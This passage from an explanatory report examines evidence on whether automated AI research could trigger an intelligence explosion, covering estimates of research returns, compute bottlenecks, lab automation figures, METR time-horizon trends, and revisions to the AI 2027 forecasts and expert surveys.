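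Such measurements would have to be accurate to be useful. In the worked case, the three values of ε led to efficiencies between 1.9 and 2.1 after the first year, a difference that noise in real data could easily hide, but by the seventh year the efficiencies were more than a millionfold apart. Even accurate measurements would cover only the range of *A* that developers have already passed through. Later, ideas may become harder to find, a new bottleneck may appear, or a new method may make progress easier. Finding that *r* is above 1 would be good evidence that full automation would start an acceleration, but weaker evidence that the acceleration would last through twenty more doublings.

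## What measurements say about self-improvement so far

No laboratory has fully automated AI research, so nobody has observed the effects. Some researchers have estimated how much AI systems speed up AI research today. Others have used records of past research to calculate *r*, the returns to research, and to project what full automation would do. The laboratories have also published figures on how much of their research AI systems carry out.

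### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the present strength of the loop that runs from better algorithms to more capable AI systems, to more research effort and back to better algorithms. Progress accelerates without added outside inputs if

*r* × *a* × *b* > 1.

Here *a* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *b* is the number of points gained when algorithms become *e* (about 2.7) times as efficient.

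When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and his co-authors used a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level fell to a third every year, which means that efficiency tripled. Research effort is harder to add up, because it consists of staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. They assumed that total effort also tripled every year, because staff numbers at the leading laboratories had grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Since both tripled, *r* equals 1.

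They took *b* from Epoch's data, in which models trained with *e* times as much computing power score about 6.5 points higher, and assumed that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They had almost no evidence about *a*, so they calculated how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The index's arbitrary scale does not affect the result, because if Epoch made its points half as large, the required gain per point and the actual gain would both halve.

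The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not then shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

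The 9 per cent figure is too high for several reasons. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and in a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would amount to 2 to 4 per cent per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so making every researcher four times as productive does not quadruple the total.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 19 per cent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that *a* probably has been rising, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore conclude that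 AI progress is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now, but could enter one soon.

Even this cautious conclusion depends on *r*, which depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that vary widely. One estimate, which covers training as a whole, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. Another estimate, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, is 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent.

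The value of 6.5 is also doubtful if the number of chips stays fixed. Gundlach and others found that many algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. If laboratories stopped enlarging their training runs, further advances of this kind might raise capabilities less than past ones did. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that laboratories might avoid this. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit ever larger runs because they were planning larger runs, and with a fixed number of chips they would look for different ones.

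### Estimates of *r* from past research

A paper from the research organisation GovAI starts by assuming that AI systems already do all AI research. It relies on estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Values in that range would mean that progress accelerates after full automation.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling by counting published papers. They compared the growth in papers with estimates of how fast software in each field had become more efficient. For language models, the central estimate of *r* was 1.89, and under their statistical model there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1.

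Papers are a poor measure of effort. Many advances in language models began in other fields. Residual connections, for example, came from computer vision and are now part of nearly every large model. Counting only papers on language leaves out that work, but counting all papers on computer vision would include many that never helped language models. The measure of progress is also poor. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement over several years, so they could not tell whether progress had sped up or slowed down as effort grew.

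Their second method measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (0.85 in natural logarithms) and computing power about 3.7-fold (1.3). They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it accounted for about that share of research spending. In logarithms, the combined effort grew by about 1.15 a year and efficiency by 1.1, so *r* was about 0.96. This measure ignores the academic research that OpenAI drew on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, total effort did too, and the true *r* is higher.

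Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at the computing power needed to run a model rather than to train it. This is closer to what the argument for an explosion requires, since it determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips. His estimate combines the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions with three estimates based on training. He divides the result by the growth in laboratory staff and gets 1.07.

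| Source | Measure of research effort | Estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and chips | 1 | none given |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and chips | 0.96 | none given |

Most of the central estimates are close to the critical value of 1. They are also less independent than a table of five rows suggests, because Whitfill is an author of two of the three papers and all three draw on a small set of published figures about staff numbers, chips and efficiency, many of them from Epoch AI.

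In every period the table covers, laboratories were rapidly increasing their computing power, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that increase. The GovAI paper acknowledges that this would make the estimates too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. It also notes that most of the estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, such as better tools and instructions, which would make them too low.

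### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

To show how fast progress could accelerate, GovAI puts Ho and Whitfill's numbers into the Jones model. The averages for the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^0.39, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. At the current pace, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

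The figure of 17 months depends on the sizes of the two exponents as well as on *r*. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Ho and Whitfill admit that their data cannot determine the exponents separately. Their λ of 1.40 is also a reason for caution, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, although researchers normally duplicate some of one another's work.

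Ord's point about the time for one cycle is also a problem for this scenario. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months or more. The GovAI paper suggests that laboratories could keep improving the same model after its initial training, or find ways to train with less computation, but says that nobody knows how far this can go. On the same figures, efficiency reaches infinity after 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up, so the model must fail soon after the point the scenario describes, if not before.

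Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is probably too weak for acceleration today, while GovAI researchers think an explosion could follow full automation. They can both be right, because the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the research AI systems do. Better models add little to total effort while people do most of the research, but once AI systems do all of it, any gain in efficiency increases the whole research workforce. The GovAI researchers accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding about the present, though they think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for acceleration.

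The papers agree less about *r*. If *r* is 1, as Cunningham and his co-authors assume, full automation in GovAI's model leads to steady exponential growth without the tenfold speed-up. If *r* is 1.89, as estimated for language models, the threshold in Cunningham's calculation drops from 15 to about 8 per cent, and the present feedback could already be strong enough. Neither group has data to show which value is correct.

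### Whether chips for experiments would run short

GovAI's scenario assumes that AI researchers have enough computing power for their experiments. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

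Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computation became cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories used more of it per employee. The stronger this response, the more easily computation and labour can substitute for each other, and the higher σ is. In this version of the analysis σ was about 2.6, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

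But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models have been growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of computation. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computation has become much cheaper. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

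They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no direct data on how much computation the companies used for research. They assumed that research always used a third as much computation as training, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run was the same every year, which they say could make their second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024 has about 90 per cent of its research computing power going to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

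The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, σ fell from 2.6 to 0.89, slightly below the critical value, so the first version no longer shows that labour can replace chips. They nevertheless describe their robustness checks as giving similar results.

Even if σ is below 1, progress could speed up a great deal before reaching the limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought uses a standard formula to calculate that, with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and chips start with equal weight in the formula, the limit is about 32 times for that σ but only twice for σ = 0.5, and there is no speed-up for σ = 0. A chip bottleneck would therefore prevent endless acceleration, but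 only a severe one would also prevent decades of progress in a year.

Ho and Whitfill consider the borderline case, σ = 1. In this case only labour grows, and it accounts for about a third of research effort, so they divide their estimates of *r* by three. All the central values then fall below 1, with the estimate for language models dropping from 1.89 to 0.63. GovAI quotes the undivided figures and treats computing power as a separate, unresolved question. That is defensible, but it means that *r* above 1 implies acceleration only if experiments are not a serious bottleneck.

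Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates an explosion in which the computing power for experiments stays constant and labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. It also assumes that half of recent AI progress came from added computing power and half from better software. With the number of chips fixed, progress would then start at half its recent pace, so automated researchers would have to make software progress twice as fast to match the old rate.

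Better predictions from small experiments would ease the shortage. If researchers can learn from an experiment a thousandth of the usual size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage does not change the condition for an explosion. The advantage would have to keep growing, for example because AI researchers became steadily better at choosing which small experiments to trust.

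### How much research AI systems already do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers divided the company's work on new models into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. GovAI reports that the share of research AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and has not published the list of tasks or the individual scores, so outsiders cannot check the result.

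Figures on programming are higher. Anthropic says that AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code measure volume, and AI systems may write longer programs than people would, or make it easy to write unimportant ones. The staff estimate that their productivity rose fourfold, half the increase in lines.

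According to GovAI, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. A few months earlier, OpenAI had said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in half a year. Companies do not usually use scarce chips on tools they consider useless, so this growth somewhat supports the surveys.

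Research requires judgement as well as writing code. To compare judgement, Anthropic gave Claude and human researchers the same decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for 2025 models. Models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem. They do much worse at finding out why a complicated system has failed. GPT-6 could not solve some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced people solve within hours or days.

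In one test, an automated system proposed ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. GovAI researchers, one of whom helped build the system, add that such workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Trehan and Chopra had language models attempt research autonomously and found weaknesses in how the models chose ideas and carried them out.

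The figures are good evidence that AI systems now do a substantial and rapidly growing part of AI research. The laboratories have commercial reasons to present their systems as useful, but the figures come from more than one company and broadly agree.

### Why automation may not compound

Automation compounds only if AI systems' improvements are large enough to speed up the next round of improvements. A rising share of automated work does not show that they are. If AI systems did 26 per cent of the work in no time at all, and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect at Anthropic may be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people still lead, but it cannot be calculated from the 26 per cent figure.

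Faster progress would not be enough to show compounding either. Laboratories keep adding staff and chips, which would speed up progress without any feedback. If efficiency improved sixfold next year instead of threefold, outsiders would need to know how much of the change came from the added staff and chips before attributing it to compounding. Companies do not publish enough about their spending for outsiders to work this out.

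A true feedback effect could also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI systems improve one part of the training process but not another. If each part accounts for half the cost, making the first part free only halves the total. They expect AI to help most with tasks where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making a program run faster, and less with new model designs.

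Tadepalli models the connection between automation and compounding. In his model, AI systems can do all research tasks up to a certain difficulty, and people have to do the rest. Progress keeps accelerating only if both efficiency and capability, which he defines as the share of tasks that AI systems can do, improve fast enough. Without gains in capability, the tasks left to people limit progress. Without gains in efficiency, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and there are no additional researchers. Research never has to be fully automated, as long as the human share shrinks quickly.

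No list of research tasks and their difficulty exists, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. From 96 of METR's test tasks, he estimates how working time is divided between short and long tasks, and he calculates that every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to added computing power. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, far above the required 1, and the 1.07 in the table for efficiency.

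Both values have wide ranges. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges and the data describe past research. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so a shortage of it could stop an explosion even when both conditions hold.

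The estimate for capability depends on strong assumptions. METR chose its tasks to test models, and real research may contain more long projects. The horizon is also measured at a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for a model to replace a person in many kinds of research. Anthropic's figures allow a crude comparison. The share of work not yet handed over to models fell from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, a logarithmic rate of about 0.70 a year. If 46 per cent of that also came from better software, Tadepalli's formula gives a return of about 0.96 instead of 3.45. These figures cover one company over five months, and they measure what people have delegated, which may lag behind what the models can do. Still, they suggest that the return for capability could be as close to the borderline as the return for efficiency.

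METR has tested directly whether more AI labour keeps producing improvements. It had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. A further 1 per cent gain costs about $2,500 of human labour, based on what contributors to the competition told METR about their work. Agents found the first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars, while people continued to find more. Cunningham and his co-authors describe the agents as able to find only the easier improvements.

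This result covers only one task, and the agents' curve comes from one run, but it bears on an important step in the argument for an intelligence explosion. GovAI calculates that OpenAI's chips could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if a model of expert ability cost no more to run than today's models. It divides the ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that the company can generate in a day by the 500,000 that a model produces in a day of research. If agents soon run out of improvements they can find, most of those 20 million would add little. More capable agents might find more, and METR could check this by repeating the test with each new model.

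The laboratories could narrow most of these uncertainties with records they already have. GovAI wants governments to consider requiring laboratories to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both.

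## How dated forecasts are made and scored

Knowing *r* exactly would not be enough to date superintelligence, because *r* describes how fast research would go once machines have taken it over. Forecasters still have to estimate when that will happen. Some extend a measured trend, some model AI progress as speeding itself up, and some ask experts. All of these methods have produced forecasts for dates that have now passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

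### Extending a trend

The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology in general. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 at the latest, technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat Adams as a forerunner of Kurzweil, who derives his 2045 date for the Singularity from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. He argues that a steeper S-curve always comes next, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

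Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks that the overall curve is an S-curve too. Past data can hardly settle this, because measures of progress over centuries are far too rough to distinguish the first half of an S-curve from an exponential. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached 10 per cent of its ceiling is only 10 per cent below the exponential curve it started on, and even at half its ceiling it is only one doubling behind. One of Modis's own S-curve forecasts was also wrong. He fitted a curve to internet use in the early 2000s and made what he called a notional forecast that use would level off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising.

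METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The data cover only a few years, but anyone can check a forecast based on them within months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a system will succeed at it, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the larger task set METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time was still seven months over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

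Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long, so the horizon would have to double five times to reach it. The table shows when the horizon would reach a month, a year and three years of work if it kept doubling at a constant rate.

| Horizon at 50 per cent success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
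|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 5.0 | February 2027 | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | December 2027 | September 2028 | November 2030 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 10.1 | May 2028 | April 2029 | October 2031 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by 20 months. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling every four months, the lower limit would put month-long tasks in November 2027 and the upper limit in February 2027, a difference of nine months.

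Choosing a doubling time requires judgment. The recent trend is more relevant if something changed in 2024, but it rests on fewer models. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR replaced some tasks and added others, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same.

Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people seems to matter less. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when only a few people tried a task. For tasks that nobody completed, it uses an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The check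 could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

A constant doubling time also does not mean that ability grows in equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then may come from crossing this easier range, which current models are well past.

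### The threshold and the success rate

The table gives dates for task lengths, but a forecaster still has to decide which length matters. Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, which they define as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Until early 2026, Kokotajlo thought this required a horizon of three years at 80 per cent success. He then lowered his estimate to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough.

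The required success rate matters as much. METR originally gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. If this ratio stays the same, requiring 80 per cent success makes every date in the column for four-month doublings about ten months later. A 50 per cent success rate can still be useful when results are easy to check, as they often are in programming.

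### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score the results. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that real tasks often depend on one another and on other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes several such differences that METR itself has listed, including that few of the tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

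Success on tidy tasks is some evidence of success on untidy ones, because a system that could not do tidy eight-hour tasks would be unlikely to manage untidy ones. But it does not establish that the system can do untidy tasks, and the difference may be large. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their AI systems complete tasks of different lengths for their own researchers. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

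Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times programmers with general skills, but someone who already knows the project may need only a tenth as long. If that explains a factor of ten, the remaining gap is three- to fourfold, which would delay the forecasts by six to eight months at four months per doubling. If timing explains none of the gap, the delay is about 20 months. Both estimates assume that the gap stays constant. Naam finds that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. This is his most serious objection, but the evidence for it covers only a few months at one company.

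METR has started to test less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both kinds of ability matter for AI research, so a forecast of when machines will take over that research cannot rely on the coding trend alone.

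### Beyond the longest tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January set included 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, they no longer show how much more it could do. Lee reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. This interval spans almost four doublings, which is too wide to show whether progress had accelerated.

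*How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 long tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were in cybersecurity or machine learning, areas in which AI companies deliberately train their models. Even if no company trains for the test itself, the results are therefore less likely to carry over to other work.

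In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports METR's warning that measurements at this level are noisy. A month of work, about 160 hours, is ten times as long, so the forecasts in the table extended the trend to ten times what METR could measure at that time. The November update includes much longer tasks, and measurements of future models will show whether the trend continues.

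### AI 2027 and the shape of its curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others published in April 2025, became the best-known dated forecast of an intelligence explosion. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research in 2027, and build ever more capable successors. The date came from models published with the scenario. One extended the trend in METR's horizon to the level of a superhuman coder. Others estimated what else such a coder would need and how much each stage of automation would speed up research.

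In the extension of METR's trend, the authors gave considerable weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. It reaches a month of work after 31 months if it starts at 15 minutes and after 40 months if it starts at 15 seconds, so a starting horizon one-sixtieth as long adds only nine months. If the doubling time stayed constant at five months, the delay would be 30 months.

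One of the main objections that the physicist and blogger titotal raised in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) was that the starting level hardly affects the forecast date. If so, the choice of curve determines much of the answer before any data are used. He also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly and that AI 2027 gave little justification for it.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the idea that the curve should bend upwards. A system that can do everything a skilled person can do, however long it takes, has no finite horizon. If such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential curve. This is a good argument that the curve eventually bends, but it does not show that the bend has begun or that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time. In August 2026 Lifland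 and colleagues still listed the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because people disagree strongly about it and different shapes lead to vastly different dates.

Users of the forum LessWrong began checking the scenario within months. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one user pointed out that the superexponential curve reached four hours at 80 per cent success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes in August. He called this strong evidence against the model and could not see how any company would close an eightfold gap that year. None did, but Naam gives a figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months too early at that point. The comparison is not exact, because METR had since changed its tasks in a way that raised some scores. Another user noted that the best score on SWE-bench,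 a test of fixing software faults, was 75 per cent, compared with the 85 per cent the scenario required.

The forecasters later graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Forecasters are not neutral judges of their own work, but this result is not very flattering. One advantage of a detailed scenario is that parts of it can be checked early, whereas a bare claim that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 could not have been checked in 2025.

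### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, has revised its dates several times. The table lists forecasts from the group and its members. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | Fully autonomous coding | 2027 |
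| December 2025, model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025, model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 per cent before 2029 |
| November 2026, all authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The rows mix different milestones and people, which makes the dates look more erratic than they were. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the journalist 一色, reports the model's dates from December 2025, but Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was then late 2029. He had also never fully shared the scenario's date. *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, a Bulgarian article in Dnes.bg based on the *Guardian*, reports him saying that the authors' timelines already extended past 2027 when they published the scenario. Even so, his median for an automated coder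 moved forward by more than a year between December and April.

The November revision followed a report by METR, whose researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for about four-fifths of the gain, AI alone makes it 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

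They derived new dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives the third quarter of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending staff members' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also reran their full model and kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which gives a median date of February 2027. The median moves later if they also require a factor of 1.2 in May, because the speedup then grows more slowly than in most of the runs.

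These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since nearly all of them continue a rise measured over about a year at a single company. The selected runs also come from the tail of a model that had just made a bad prediction. In August, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November a probability of less than 4 per cent. The authors say they could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong, and if the fault is in its structure, selecting runs does not remove it.

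The evidence is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts, calling them proprietary. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but laboratories also spend on staff and experiments. If AI contributed much less than 80 per cent, the case for 2027 is considerably weaker.

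### Asking experts

Surveys can draw on knowledge that trend lines don't capture, but the answers depend on who replies and how the question is worded. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. Of the respondents, 25 per cent chose more than 50 years, 19 per cent chose 50, and 17 per cent chose 20, which had proved too short by the early 1990s.

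In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe Michie's poll and their own, conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The mean year for the 50 per cent chance was later, 2081, because a few people chose very distant dates. For the 90 per cent chance, about one respondent in six answered "never", and the averages exclude these answers.

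Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and 115 of those 170 had taken part in conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise. Fisher and Severini argue that such surveys hide assumptions that come from the Singularity movement and make them seem scientifically credible. In their view, Bostrom in *Superintelligence* rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments but then relied on experts who probably held their views because of those arguments.

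Müller and Bostrom's results for separate groups provide a partial check on the effect of selection. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040 among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, and 2050 among the most cited AI researchers, who had no special connection to the organisers. Selection therefore seems to explain a difference of about ten years. It matters more for estimates of what happens after machines reach the human level. Conference participants gave a 90 per cent chance that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years, while the most cited researchers gave 50 per cent. We cannot tell from these figures where the respondents got their opinions. If many of them were repeating Kurzweil's extrapolation, the survey is not independent support for it, though that would not make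 the extrapolation wrong.

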